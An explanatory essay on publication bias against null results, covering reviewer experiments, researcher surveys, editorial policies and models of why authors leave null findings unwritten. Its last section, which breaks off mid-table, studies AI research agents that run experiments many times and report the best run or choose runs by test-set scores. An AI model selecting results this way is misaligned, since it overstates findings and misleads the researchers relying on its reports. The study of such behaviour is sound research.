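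In 2010, Gwendolyn Emerson, Seth Leopold and colleagues published a larger and simpler experiment. They invented a randomised trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. All the patients supposedly got a dose before the operation, and half got another 24 hours of treatment afterwards. In one version of the manuscript, one regimen worked better, and in the other there was no difference. Science News' *Journal bias* explains that the team chose a question on which surgeons disagreed, so that either answer would matter to patients. They planted the same five errors in both versions.

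The team assigned one version or the other to 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, the American edition of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* (JBJS) and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* (CORR). Of these, 210 returned a review. The reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript during the year, but nobody told them that this was it.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
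|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication, both journals | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Recommended publication, JBJS | 98% | 71% |
| Recommended publication, CORR | 97% | 90% |
| Planted errors found, average out of 5 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods section | 8.24 | 7.53 |

The methods sections were identical, so the lower score is hard to justify. Reviewers of the no-difference version found twice as many errors as reviewers of the positive version, although they still missed more than four out of five. A null result seems to have made reviewers look harder for problems with the trial, and a positive result seems to have made them less careful. This affects the literature even when the journal accepts both papers, because the positive one is published with more of its errors uncorrected.

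The penalty was 27 points at JBJS and 7 at CORR, where it was not statistically significant. With roughly 50 reviewers in each group, the gap between the journals probably isn't just chance, so the penalty seems to vary a good deal even within the same specialty. All of these figures come from one manuscript, and recruiting more reviewers wouldn't show how they would have treated a different one.

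Reviewers may not know that the result has swayed them. *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Atkinson and colleagues in which reviewers saw a manuscript with a p-value below 0.01, 0.10 or 0.25. They were three times less likely to reject the significant version, but those who rejected the others often blamed the study's design, which was the same in all three.

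Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, tried the method at a psychology conference they were organising by adding a dummy abstract to the real submissions. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* reports that the 127 reviewers rated the version with a significant result about one point higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.039). Elson and colleagues thought the effect too small to change acceptance rates much. It might be larger elsewhere, since the division running the conference was unusually keen on open science (the keynote speaker was Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who often writes about publication bias). But it might be smaller for full papers, since a 300-word abstract gives reviewers little to judge except the result.

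### The null result penalty among economists

*The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed of these experiments. Of the 14,087 researchers invited from the 200 top-ranked economics institutions, 480 (3.4%) completed the survey. About a quarter of respondents were PhD students, and 15% of those whose careers were known had edited a journal. Each respondent read four short descriptions of studies (vignettes) drawn from a set of five.

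One vignette described a trial that gave $8,000 to randomly chosen students from poor families in Texas. In the significant version, the money raised the share who finished a bachelor's degree by 6.6 percentage points, and in the null version by 1.1 points. Both versions had a sample of 1,188 students and a standard error of 2.9 points, so the estimates were equally precise. The test statistic was about 2.3 in the significant version and 0.4 in the null version.

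Chopra and colleagues also randomly varied several other things:

- Some vignettes included a forecast by experts, who had predicted either a large effect or almost none.
- Half of the respondents saw standard errors and the other half saw p-values.
- The study's authors were professors or PhD students, at a higher- or lower-ranked university. These details were mainly there to disguise the purpose of the experiment.
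- The journal in question was either a general one or one devoted to the field.

Respondents estimated the chance that the journal would eventually publish the study. Then they rated either its quality or its importance, and guessed how other researchers in the field would rate it.

| | Effect of a null result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publication | −14.1 percentage points | −16.2 to −11.9 |
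| Quality, own rating | −37.3% of a standard deviation | −49.6 to −25.0 |
| Quality, expected rating by others | −46.0% | −58.1 to −33.8 |
| Importance, own rating | −32.5% | −43.0 to −21.9 |
| Importance, expected rating by others | −41.7% | −52.6 to −30.7 |

The fall of 14.1 points, from roughly 56% to 42%, is a 24.9% reduction. The fall in quality would move a study from the middle of the distribution to about the 35th percentile. Respondents expected their colleagues to be a little harsher than they were.

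The penalty was about the same in all five vignettes, for general and field journals, and for PhD students and people who had edited journals. It was also about the same among econometricians, whose training might have been expected to reduce it. The comparison with editors rests on fewer than 70 people, so it can't rule out a moderate difference, but inexperience doesn't explain the penalty. The first vignette alone gave similar estimates, so the penalty didn't depend on respondents seeing both kinds of result.

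The publication penalty was 3.7 points larger among respondents who saw p-values instead of standard errors, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). P-values also increased the penalty on quality ratings by 34.4% of a standard deviation (p = 0.005). If half of the respondents saw each format, the quality penalty was about 20% of a standard deviation with standard errors and 55% with p-values. The two formats give the same information, because readers can calculate the standard error from the estimate and the p-value. The format made no difference to the penalty on importance.

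### Whether a null result is evidence of a bad study

A reader might have a good reason to think less of a study with a null result. Some aspects of quality don't show in a paper, such as how clearly the experimenters explained the task to participants. A badly run study is more likely to miss a real effect, so if the effect was probably real, a null result suggests that the study was badly run.

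Chopra and colleagues put this into a small model. Let p be the reader's prior probability that the effect exists, and suppose that a study of quality q gives the right answer with probability π(q), which is higher for good studies than for bad ones. Then

P(null result | q) = p × (1 − π(q)) + (1 − p) × π(q)

Good studies produce fewer null results than bad ones exactly when p is above one half. Suppose the reader is 70% sure that the effect exists (p = 0.7), that good studies are right 90% of the time and bad ones 60%, and that half of all studies are good. A good study then gives a null result with probability 0.34 and a bad one with probability 0.46. After seeing a null result, even an unprejudiced reader should lower their estimate of the chance that the study is good from 50% to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.46), or about 43%.

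If respondents reasoned like this, a forecast of a large effect should have made them think worse of a study that found no effect, and a forecast of no effect should have made them more lenient. The quality ratings show neither pattern, though the estimates are too noisy to rule the model out.

A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the model. Chopra and colleagues gave 95 PhD students and early-career economists all five vignettes and asked how precisely each study had estimated its main result. These respondents rated the precision of the null results 1.267 standard deviations lower, although the sample sizes and standard errors were the same. They also thought the null studies were 19.8 percentage points less likely to be published. Chopra and colleagues suspect that researchers use significance as a shortcut for judging precision. Some respondents may instead have compared the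 standard error with the estimate, and a standard error of 2.9 looks small beside an estimate of 6.6 but large beside one of 1.1. That is a natural way to read the question, but like the shortcut, it makes any estimate near zero look imprecise, however large the study was.

### Authors, reviewers and editors given the same choice

In *The role of results in deciding to publish*, Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2023) asked researchers what they would do with a study themselves, whereas the economists judged how a journal would treat one. The researchers, who worked in ecology, economics, medicine and psychology, read descriptions of two studies, one with a p-value of 0.02 and the other 0.26. Authors said how likely they were to write up and submit each study, reviewers how likely they were to recommend it, and editors how likely they were to accept it.

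| Role | Respondents | Average preference for the significant study | Practically no preference (within 5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 65 | 25 points | 45% |
| Reviewers | 60 | 14 points | 60% |
| Editors | 171 | 17 points | 48% |

All three groups preferred the significant study on average, but about half of the respondents had practically no preference, while others had a very strong one. Among the 35 people who said the p-value was decisive for them, the average gap was 52 points.

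The survey software randomly assigned researchers from the same pool to answer as authors or reviewers, so the difference between 25 and 14 points estimates the effect of the role itself. It suggests that researchers are harder on their own null results than on other people's. The estimate isn't very firm, since a conventional 95% interval would run from about 1 to 20 points, and Muradchanian and colleagues found only weak evidence of a difference in their own Bayesian tests. They conclude that all three groups contribute to publication bias and that the data don't show which contributes most.

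Respondents saw both p-values and almost nothing else about the studies, and some wrote in to say they had guessed the survey's purpose. People who know the survey is about publication bias may claim to be fairer than they are. But people with only a p-value to go on may give it more weight than they would in a real paper.

### Later experiments disagree about quality

Jerke, Velicu and Rauhut (2022), in *A biased mind*, ran a much bigger survey of 15,778 scientists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Respondents thought a study was less likely to be published if its result was insignificant, and they rated its methods and contribution lower. Professors reacted least to the lack of significance. The penalty was the same for a study with 951 participants as for one with 159, although a null result from the larger study is much stronger evidence against an effect large enough to matter. In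 their comments, respondents tended to mark studies down for insignificant results rather than up for significant ones.

Schiekiera, Eichel and colleagues had 303 researchers judge 16 fictitious abstracts, first quickly and then after reflection (*Publication Bias in Academic Decision-Making in Clinical Psychology*, 2025). The researchers thought the nonsignificant abstracts less likely to be submitted, read or cited, and reflection rarely changed their minds. They did not penalise results that contradicted the abstract's hypothesis, which surprised Schiekiera and is hard to reconcile with Mahoney's view that reviewers reward papers for confirming a hypothesis.

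The newest publication found no penalty for nonsignificant results. Augusteijn and colleagues had 800 psychology academics and students each rate the quality of one abstract. Ratings were higher for a study of 540 people than for one of 54, but significance made no difference. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so it should easily have detected one as large as Chopra and colleagues found. The paper came out in September 2026, but the researchers surveyed the academics in early 2020, so it can't be evidence of a recent change in attitudes.

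Psychologists may have become wary of significant results sooner than economists did, after the failed replications of the 2010s. The questions also differed. Chopra and colleagues asked about publication before quality, which may have made respondents think about what journals prefer, whereas Augusteijn and colleagues asked for a quality rating straight after the abstract. Researchers consistently expect null results to do worse at journals, but it is less certain whether they think the studies themselves are worse.

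### Squaring the experiments with journal records

The Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?* presents the journal studies as proof that editors are just as likely to accept nonsignificant findings as significant ones. The experiments suggest otherwise. Both kinds of evidence exist for one journal, JBJS. Okike and colleagues tracked real submissions there, and a few years later Emerson's team tested its reviewers. James Heckman co-authored both studies.

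In the experiment, JBJS reviewers were 1.38 times as likely to recommend the positive version. Among real manuscripts, the journal accepted 21.3% of the positive ones and 23.0% of the neutral and negative ones. If its decisions had followed the reviewers' ratio in the experiment, it would have accepted about 15% of the neutral and negative ones.

Chance alone is a poor explanation. If neutral and negative papers had an acceptance rate of 15%, their odds ratio compared with positive papers would be about 0.67. The raw estimate was 1.10, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.58, which excludes 0.67. After adjustment for the papers' scientific characteristics, however, the estimate falls to 0.92, and the interval, 0.62 to 1.35, includes 0.67. The adjustment moves the estimate in the direction that Senn's argument about selective submission predicts, but not far. For stronger null papers to offset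 a penalty as large as the reviewers', those papers would have needed an acceptance rate of about 32% had their results been positive, one and a half times the positive papers' actual rate.

Editors may also have discounted the reviewers' preference. Most of Emerson's reviewers recommended even the no-difference version, but JBJS accepted only about one manuscript in five, so most decisions had to depend on more than whether reviewers recommended acceptance. In Okike and colleagues' adjusted analysis, the only significant predictor was a study's level of evidence. Brodeur and colleagues found a similar pattern in the economics journal's files, where reviewers leaned towards significant results but peer review as a whole changed little. Editors probably share the reviewers' preference to some degree, though. Those in Muradchanian and colleagues' survey admitted to a 17-point gap, and those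 in the economists' sample had about the same penalty as everyone else.

The survey experiments are easier to reconcile with the records, because respondents rated studies on a slider and didn't decide whether to publish them. Chopra and colleagues' respondents gave the significant studies a 56% chance of publication on average, yet one of the journals they were asked about, the *Journal of Human Resources*, accepts about 6% of submissions. Estimates that far off can't be literal forecasts, so the 14-point penalty is better read as showing that respondents thought null results had a worse chance, rather than how much worse. An editor also weighs the whole manuscript and two or three reports, which is far more information than a paragraph with one number in it.

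So readers do penalise null results, though probably less in real decisions than in experiments. Some of the remaining penalty could be missing from journals' records if authors submit only their stronger null results. How much is missing depends on how selective authors are, which neither the experiments nor the records measure.

### Whether journals should prefer some results

Journals have limited space, and some economists defend using it selectively. Chopra and colleagues discuss a formal argument by Alexander Frankel and Maximilian Kasy (2022) that if the aim of publishing is to improve policy decisions, journals should favour surprising findings, because a finding that everyone expected would not change those decisions.

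The Texas vignette shows how this works. Treat the experts' average forecast as the prior belief, and the spread of their forecasts (a standard deviation of 3.2 points) as its uncertainty. The updated belief is then a weighted average of forecast and result, and the weight on the result is

3.2² / (3.2² + 2.9²) ≈ 0.55

| Experts predicted | Study found | Updated belief | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
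| 5.7 points | 1.1 (null) | 3.2 | −2.5 |
| 5.7 points | 6.6 (significant) | 6.2 | +0.5 |
| 0.2 points | 1.1 (null) | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| 0.2 points | 6.6 (significant) | 3.7 | +3.5 |

Suppose a state will pay for the grants if it expects them to raise graduation by at least 3.5 points. A journal that wanted to help the state would publish the null result when experts expected a large effect and the significant result when they expected almost none, because only those results would change the state's decision.

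A rule of favoring surprising results would excuse much of what looks like publication bias. In a field where most new ideas fail and everyone knows it, null results are usually unsurprising, so a journal following the rule would reject most of them. It would also reject significant results that only confirm what experts already thought.

A preference for surprising results doesn't explain the publication penalty for null results that economists described. If they thought journals rewarded surprise, they should have expected a smaller penalty when experts had predicted a large effect. Instead, the penalty was 6.3 points larger than in vignettes with no forecast (p = 0.018), while a forecast of almost no effect made no clear difference. The contrast between the two kinds of forecast is only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and the economists could be wrong about what journals do.

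The argument also cannot justify giving identical methods a lower score or checking positive papers less carefully for errors. A journal that publishes only surprising findings needs to check them more carefully, because chance and mistakes can also produce surprising findings.

Even a journal that followed the rule perfectly would mislead readers who took its papers as a fair sample. Frankel and Kasy recognise this trade-off, since valid inference from published studies requires that publication not depend on significance. In *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, Heesen and Bright (2025) use a Bayesian model to argue that the bias needn't harm a scientist who knows about it, though they still think it is bad for science. Scarce space is a reason to keep an expected null result out of a leading journal, but not out of a public archive, where space costs almost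 nothing.

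## Why authors leave null results unwritten

Most of the missing null studies in the ethics cohorts and the TESS audits were never submitted to a journal, so it was their authors who decided to stop. If they stopped because they expected reviewers to reject the paper, then reviewers cause part of the bias even though they never saw these studies.

### Rejection, boredom and doubt

Most of the TESS researchers who explained why they left a null result unwritten said they expected it to be rejected. Authors may also lose interest because they find the result dull or need the time for a newer project. Medical investigators cited lack of time or low priority far more often than fear of rejection. Some authors doubt their own study. If they were fairly sure that an effect exists, they may blame the null result on the sample or the questionnaire, and may not want to publish a finding they don't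 believe.

The motives matter because each needs a different remedy. A promise of fair treatment from journals should persuade authors who feared rejection to submit, but it won't give a bored author more time or repair a study that its author distrusts. The motives are hard to tell apart, because an author who expects rejection may mention only a lack of time.

### A model of anticipated rejection

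Senn's inequality for submitting a finished manuscript also works one step earlier, when the author has a result but no paper. Writing is worthwhile when

believed chance of acceptance × value of publication > cost of writing and submitting

An author's break-even chance is the lowest chance of acceptance that makes a paper worth writing. It equals the value of the time needed to write the paper divided by the value of publishing it. Fear of rejection lowers the author's estimate of the chance of acceptance. Loss of interest lowers the value of publishing, or raises the value of the time because the author could spend it on another project. Doubt about the result can lower both the estimated chance and the value of publishing, since reviewers may find a flaw and publishing a wrong result could embarrass the author.

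Suppose that 1,000 studies have positive results and 1,000 have null results. Suppose also that journals eventually accept 50% of positive papers and 40% of null ones, and that authors know these rates.

| Authors' break-even chances | Positive papers written | Null papers written | Positive papers published | Null papers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45% | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 35% to 50% | 1,000 | 333 | 500 | 133 |
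| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 500 | 400 | 250 | 160 |

In the top row, a ten-point preference among reviewers leaves no null papers at all. The middle row is more realistic, and its write-up rates of 100% for positive results and 33% for null results happen to be close to the 96% and 35% in the first TESS audit. In this row, journals publish 367 fewer null papers than positive ones. Reviewers rejected only about 33 of the missing papers because of their results, and authors never wrote the rest. By the logarithmic method used for the TESS data, 83% of the gap arises before submission. Yet the reviewers' preference causes the whole gap. If reviewers dropped that preference and authors knew, authors would write up all 1,000 null results and journals would publish 500.

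The multiplier is large only when many authors are close to their break-even point. In the bottom row, few are, and the write-up ratio is 1.25, the same as the acceptance ratio. Nobody seems to have measured how break-even chances are spread among real authors.

We can't infer authors' motives from write-up rates either. Authors would again write up 333 null results if reviewers were neutral but a null paper was worth a fifth less to its author because it would attract fewer citations. A 50% chance of that smaller reward is worth the same as a 40% chance of the full one.

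### If authors are wrong about reviewers

Authors act on their estimate of the chance of acceptance, which may be wrong. With break-even chances still between 35% and 50%, the next table shows how many of the 1,000 null studies journals publish.

| | Authors expect 50% acceptance | Authors expect 40% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Journals accept 50% of null papers | 500 | 167 |
| Journals accept 40% of null papers | 400 | 133 |

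If journals become neutral but authors don't notice, the number of published null studies rises only from 133 to 167. Persuading authors that journals are neutral raises it to 400 even if the journals haven't changed, although authors would presumably find out after enough rejections.

Too much pessimism is harder to correct. In the top right cell, the journals are neutral, but two-thirds of authors with null results never submit them and so never learn this. The journals they read contain 500 positive papers and 167 null ones, which looks like proof that null results are hard to publish, so the false belief can last a long time.

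The model can also be used to test whether authors overestimate the penalty for null results. Authors who do should submit only their best null papers, so neutral journals should accept null papers more often than positive ones. Journals in the later TESS audit did accept null papers more often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### What psychologists said they would do

*Consequences of prejudice against the null hypothesis* (Anthony Greenwald, 1975) models the publication process with separate probabilities for what investigators do with a result and what editors do with a manuscript. To estimate these probabilities, Greenwald surveyed authors and reviewers in social psychology and received 75 replies. The 36 authors who replied put their chance of submitting a significant result at 0.59 and a null result at 0.06, according to *Are Null Results Becoming an Endangered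 Species in Marketing?* (Hubbard and Armstrong, 1992).

These are intentions rather than behaviour, but they fit what happened in the psychology department that Cooper and colleagues studied, where researchers submitted hardly any of their nonsignificant studies.

Greenwald also asked researchers what they would do after a first full test of their main hypothesis. They put their chance of repeating the study, exactly or with changes, at 0.62 after an insignificant result and 0.36 after a significant one. The difference suggests that they doubted null results, since a researcher who trusted one would have less reason to repeat the study. But a researcher who trusted the null result and thought it unpublishable might also try again in the hope of a significant result.

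Psychologists had some reason to expect journals to reject null results. A former editor of the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* had openly said that insignificant results should not take up journal space. In a 1977 survey, editors and advisory board members at 19 management and social science journals said that insignificant results would substantially reduce a manuscript's chances of acceptance, even if it was otherwise competent and topical.

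The best figures from this period come from Coursol and Wagner's 1986 survey of counselling psychologists, which Hubbard and Armstrong also report. The psychologists had submitted 82% of their studies with positive outcomes and 43% of those with neutral or negative outcomes. Journals accepted 80% of the 106 positive papers and half of the 28 neutral or negative ones. The ratio of these acceptance rates is 1.6, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.3, which is larger than the ratios in most of the journal files. The difference in submission rates accounts for a little more than half of the overall gap in publication. People may misremember what happened to their papers, but if these figures are about right, an author who would submit only with a 60% or 70% chance of acceptance was correct to hold back a null result.

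Other authors were too pessimistic. Of those who had published empirical articles in education and psychology journals in 1988, 61% believed that only significant findings would be published. That was not literally true, since journals had accepted 14 of the 28 null papers in Coursol and Wagner's survey. But it was an easy mistake for journal readers to make. In the three marketing journals that Hubbard and Armstrong sampled, the share of null results among papers with significance tests fell from 11.4% in the 1970s to 5.7% in the 1980s. Hubbard and Armstrong couldn't tell whether editors or authors were responsible, and ordinary subscribers had even less information.

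### Springer Nature's survey

The largest recent survey, reported in the publisher Springer Nature's white paper *The state of null results* (2025), covered 11,069 researchers in 166 countries. A null result meant any outcome that did not confirm the desired hypothesis, a broader category than statistically insignificant results. According to Springer Nature's summary, *What 11,000 researchers said about null results*, 53% had obtained mostly or solely null results in at least one project. Of those, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal.

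The chapter *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* looks at 1,489 people who had null results and thought it important to share them, but had not tried to. They could choose several concerns from a list:

| Concern about publishing null results | Share |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept them | 69% |
| Not knowing which journals to try | 52% |
| Not knowing that publishing them was possible | 37% |
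| Fewer citations | 35% |
| No incentive | 32% |
| Co-authors would not want to | 25% |
| Peers might think less of them | 21% |
| Too time-consuming | 20% |
| Embarrassment or a sense of failure | 16% |

Fear of rejection is by far the most common reason given, partly because of how Springer Nature chose these respondents. The group excluded researchers who saw no point in sharing null results, so the survey would miss many people who had lost interest. The list of reasons also left out doubts about the study itself. The figures show that fear of rejection is common among authors who would like to publish, but not that it is the main reason null results go unpublished.

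The 37% who didn't know that null results could be published were wrong. It is harder to tell whether the 82% of all respondents who agreed that journals are less likely to accept null results were right. Of the 2,119 who had submitted a mainly null manuscript, 58% said the latest one was accepted, 37% said it was rejected and the rest couldn't remember. These authors probably had better papers or more confidence than those who never submitted one. Springer Nature didn't ask how positive papers had fared, so the survey can't show whether null papers did worse.

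Among authors whose null papers were rejected, 93% thought the null results had contributed to the decision. Authors rarely know this for certain, and many papers with positive results are rejected too.

Null papers that are eventually accepted can also take a lot of work to publish. An American physicist said that a null paper was rejected three times before a journal took it, whereas a positive result usually needed only one submission. A medical researcher in Denmark tried 12 journals over about two years, and had to make the paper's message less negative before one accepted it. In the model, repeated submissions add to the time and effort a null paper takes, even if some journal always accepts it in the end. The model's inequality compares that effort with the benefits of publishing, and about a quarter of respondents (26%) agreed that writing up a null result takes more time and effort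 than the benefits justify.

Fears about reputation look exaggerated. Of 1,228 researchers who had published null results in a journal, 8% said peers had viewed them negatively and 6% reported harm to their careers. But researchers who expected a hostile reception would have been less likely to publish theirs.

Springer Nature, which ran this survey, has a financial interest in the subject. It earns money from publishing papers, and it recommends that funders help pay the fees for publishing null results. It recruited respondents mainly through its own mailing lists, websites and social media, and people who care about null results were probably more likely to answer. The answers may still be accurate, but the percentages aren't reliable estimates for all researchers.

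### How rare null results are in political science

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, measured the outcome of this selection across political science. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to extract information from 101,475 articles that 156 journals in the field had published since 2010. In a validation test, the model missed fewer features of the articles than trained graduate students did. They classified results by what authors put in the abstract, reasoning that this shows which findings authors consider most important.

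Of the 39,820 articles that used statistical inference, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract, 18% reported at least one null result, and 1.7% reported only null results.

To judge how odd this is, Briggs and colleagues estimated how many null results political scientists should be getting. They assumed that three-quarters of the hypotheses are true, that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time (an earlier estimate for the discipline) and that 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out significant by chance. The share of tests with a null result is then

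1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

If a study has five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, all five will be null about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Assuming every study with a significant result gets published, a study with only null results must have just a 3.8% chance of appearing with a null result in its abstract to match the published abstracts. A study with a significant result is therefore about 26 times as likely to be published. An individual test result is over 100 times as likely to be published if it is significant.

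These ratios are far higher than in the first TESS audit, which found strong results about three times as likely to be published as null ones. Part of the difference probably comes from what each method counts. The TESS archive lists each experiment once, while the political science model counts every test that somebody might have reported, including quick, forgotten ones. It also counts null results that authors left out of the abstract or turned into significant ones by trying other analyses. The model's assumed 25% chance of detecting a true effect also matters, because TESS requires larger samples than that implies. More optimistic assumptions generally reduce the estimated selection, though Briggs and colleagues found it strong across all the combinations they considered reasonable.

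The researchers say their data can't separate authors' selection from journals', and conclude that publishing null results must be very hard "or authors must perceive it to be". The breakdowns give only hints. Null-only abstracts made up 2.3% of statistical articles in the top three journals, close to the 1.7% overall, and their share barely changed between 2010 and 2024. Among pre-registered studies it was 6.3%. Pre-registration limits what authors can do with their data, so the higher share might mean that authors' freedom accounts for some of the shortage of null results. But reviewers may also trust a pre-registered null result more, and researchers who pre-register may have been more willing to report null results anyway.

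### When health economics journals asked for null results

In February 2015 the editors of eight health economics journals announced that good studies had "potential scientific and publication merit" whether or not they rejected a null hypothesis. *Editorial Statement on Negative Findings*, as reproduced by the American Society of Health Economists, encourages authors to submit such studies. The editors hoped to discourage authors from withholding good null studies and from searching the data for significant results. They also promised to remind reviewers of the policy with each invitation to review.

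The editorial statement is the closest thing to a test of anticipated rejection, because the editors were trying to change what authors believe. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur (2019), in *Publication Bias and Editorial Statement on Negative Findings*, collected test statistics from 230 articles in five of the eight journals that issued the statement. For comparison, they used *Labour Economics* and the *Journal of Public Economics*, which did not issue it. They sorted papers by whether they were submitted and published before or after the statement.

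| Test statistics significant at the 5% level | Submitted and published before | Submitted before, published after | Submitted and published after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health economics journals | 55.5% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Comparison journals | 47.1% | 53.8% | 53.0% |

After the statement, the share of significant results fell by about 12 percentage points in the health economics journals and rose by about 6 in the comparison journals. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur subtract one change from the other and estimate an effect of −18 points, with a standard error of 7.5. A third of this comes from the rise in the comparison journals, which has a standard error of 5.5 and could be chance. The 12-point fall has a standard error of 5.0, which is fairly good evidence of a decline, but the true effect may be smaller than 18 points.

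The timing of the fall is more informative than its size. The papers in the middle column were submitted before the statement came out, so it can't have influenced the decision to submit them, yet they already show the whole fall. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur take this as a sign that editors' preferences had changed. Reviewers' preferences may have changed too, and authors may have felt freer to keep insignificant estimates when they revised.

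The fall in the share of significant tests also implies that the journals had insignificant results available to publish, so authors had not withheld all such results for fear of rejection. But the share counts individual tests, and the average health economics article contained about 54 of them. It can fall because papers with positive findings report more of their insignificant tests, even if the number of papers with a null main finding does not increase.

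The evidence that authors later responded to the policy statement is weaker. Among papers submitted after it, 44% of tests were significant in those from 2015 and 2016, compared with 36% in those from 2017 onwards. The delay would make sense if authors needed time to hear of the policy, believe it and write up results they would otherwise have dropped. But each period has so few papers that the difference may be noise.

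Nobody counted null submissions, but two co-editors guessed that their journals were receiving somewhat more of them. Blanco-Perez and Brodeur also collected 94 health economics working papers, which authors circulate before journals decide on them, and found that the share of significant tests fell from 44% in 2014 to 38% in 2018. This suggests that the journals had not simply drawn null results away from other journals. But Blanco-Perez and Brodeur had no working papers from another field for comparison, so they could not attribute the fall to the statement.

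The 2014 working papers also had a lower share of significant tests than the articles the health economics journals published before the statement (44% against 55%). If the two groups are comparable, some selection happened between working paper and journal, a stage where authors, reviewers and editors all influence what gets published. This is only suggestive, because many working papers go to other journals or to none.

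### What the statement implies about each motive

The episode suggests that authors who feared rejection were at least partly right. If the health economics journals had already been neutral toward null results, editors and reviewers would have had little reason to treat waiting manuscripts differently after the statement, and the share of significant tests in those manuscripts would not have fallen. Authors may still have overestimated the risk. The statement changed the journals' conduct and authors' expectations at about the same time, so the data can't show how many null results authors would have submitted if their expectations alone had changed.

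The statement did little for authors who had lost interest, because it offered no money or shorter format, and a null paper still takes as long to write. It could help indirectly if some of these authors had lost interest because they saw no chance of publication.

Authors who blamed their null results on bad design had even less reason to respond, because the editors welcomed only "well-designed, well-executed" work. The invitation might still have reassured authors whose only evidence of bad design was the null result itself.

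Pre-results review, in which a journal promises publication before the results are known, could separate these motives better than a statement could. Briggs and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in psychology by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, in which 96% of ordinary articles reported significant results but only 44% of articles accepted in this way did. The gap doesn't measure authors' fear of rejection alone, because the promise also keeps reviewers from rejecting a paper for its results, and the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. A more direct measure would be how often authors abandon an accepted proposal after a null result. They no longer have to fear rejection because of the result, so those who still don't write the paper have presumably lost interest or stopped trusting the study.

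## What AI research agents choose to report

An AI agent's logs record every experiment it runs, including the ones it leaves out of the paper. Researchers who study human authors rarely have a record like this, so they have had to ask survey researchers and medical investigators what happened to their null results.

So far, the evidence on AI agents mostly concerns selection within a study. In most of the tests, the agent had to submit a paper whatever it found, so it couldn't withhold a study because the result was null. It could still run an experiment many times and report only the best run, which is closer to p-hacking.

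### The AI Scientist's null result

In 2025 The AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana AI, wrote a paper reporting a null result, and it passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Yamada and colleagues describe it as the first fully AI-generated paper to do so.

The system keeps the best of many runs at several points. An earlier account by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), from when its models included OpenAI's o1, describes four stages of experiments: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time. In each stage, the system writes and runs several versions of an experiment in parallel. A language model selects which ones to develop further based on their performance, how training went and the quality of the plots. At the end of each stage, the model selects the best version as the starting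 point for the next.

The AI Scientist then repeats the winning experiment with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training, and calculates a mean and a standard deviation. If the experiment won because of a lucky seed, it will probably do worse in the repeats, and the mean will reflect that. But the repeats are scored on the same data, so they don't help if the experiment won because it happened to suit that data.

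Yamada and colleagues also did some of the selecting themselves, keeping the most promising outputs at each stage and ending up with three manuscripts to submit. They checked whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. None of these criteria concerns the result, but the result might well have influenced which outputs seemed promising.

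Yamada and colleagues say that without this filtering, the system would have written the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that the AI wrote the papers, but three hand-picked manuscripts can't show how often the system writes up its null results.

The successful paper tested whether penalising a neural network for large changes between its internal representations at successive steps would help it combine familiar parts into new wholes. On made-up arithmetic expressions, the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made results worse. The workshop's reviewers scored the paper 6 ("weak accept"), 7 ("accept") and 6, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. They liked its clear account of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why anyone should have expected the method to work.

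Yamada and colleagues withdrew the paper, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated submission. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two manuscripts did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", solicits interesting negative results. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Yamada and colleagues had also prompted the system with the workshop's theme, which included ideas that had failed to improve deep learning. Both the prompt and the venue therefore favored negative results. The episode shows that an agent can write an acceptable null paper on request, but not what the same system would have reported to a venue that preferred improvements.

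### Choosing runs by their test scores

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether agents favour runs with good results. They examined Agent Laboratory and the version of The AI Scientist that wrote the workshop papers, both of which can carry out a whole project without human help. They mostly kept the systems' default models but replaced The AI Scientist's coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was no longer available, with OpenAI's o3-mini. The findings therefore apply to models that are now well out of date.

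Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the first, use the second (the validation data) to choose between versions, and save the third (the test data) for a single final measurement. A researcher who tries many versions on the test data and reports the best one will overstate how well it works, because its score will be partly due to luck.

Luo and colleagues invented a task to keep the systems from relying on memorised answers. Each system had to build a model that sorts sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. From each project's logs, the researchers took five candidate runs that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They made a second set by reversing the test scores, so that the run with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They then had each system's own selection mechanism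 choose from both sets, ten times per project for 20 projects, which gave 200 choices per condition.

| Run's rank on training and validation data | The AI Scientist, original test scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
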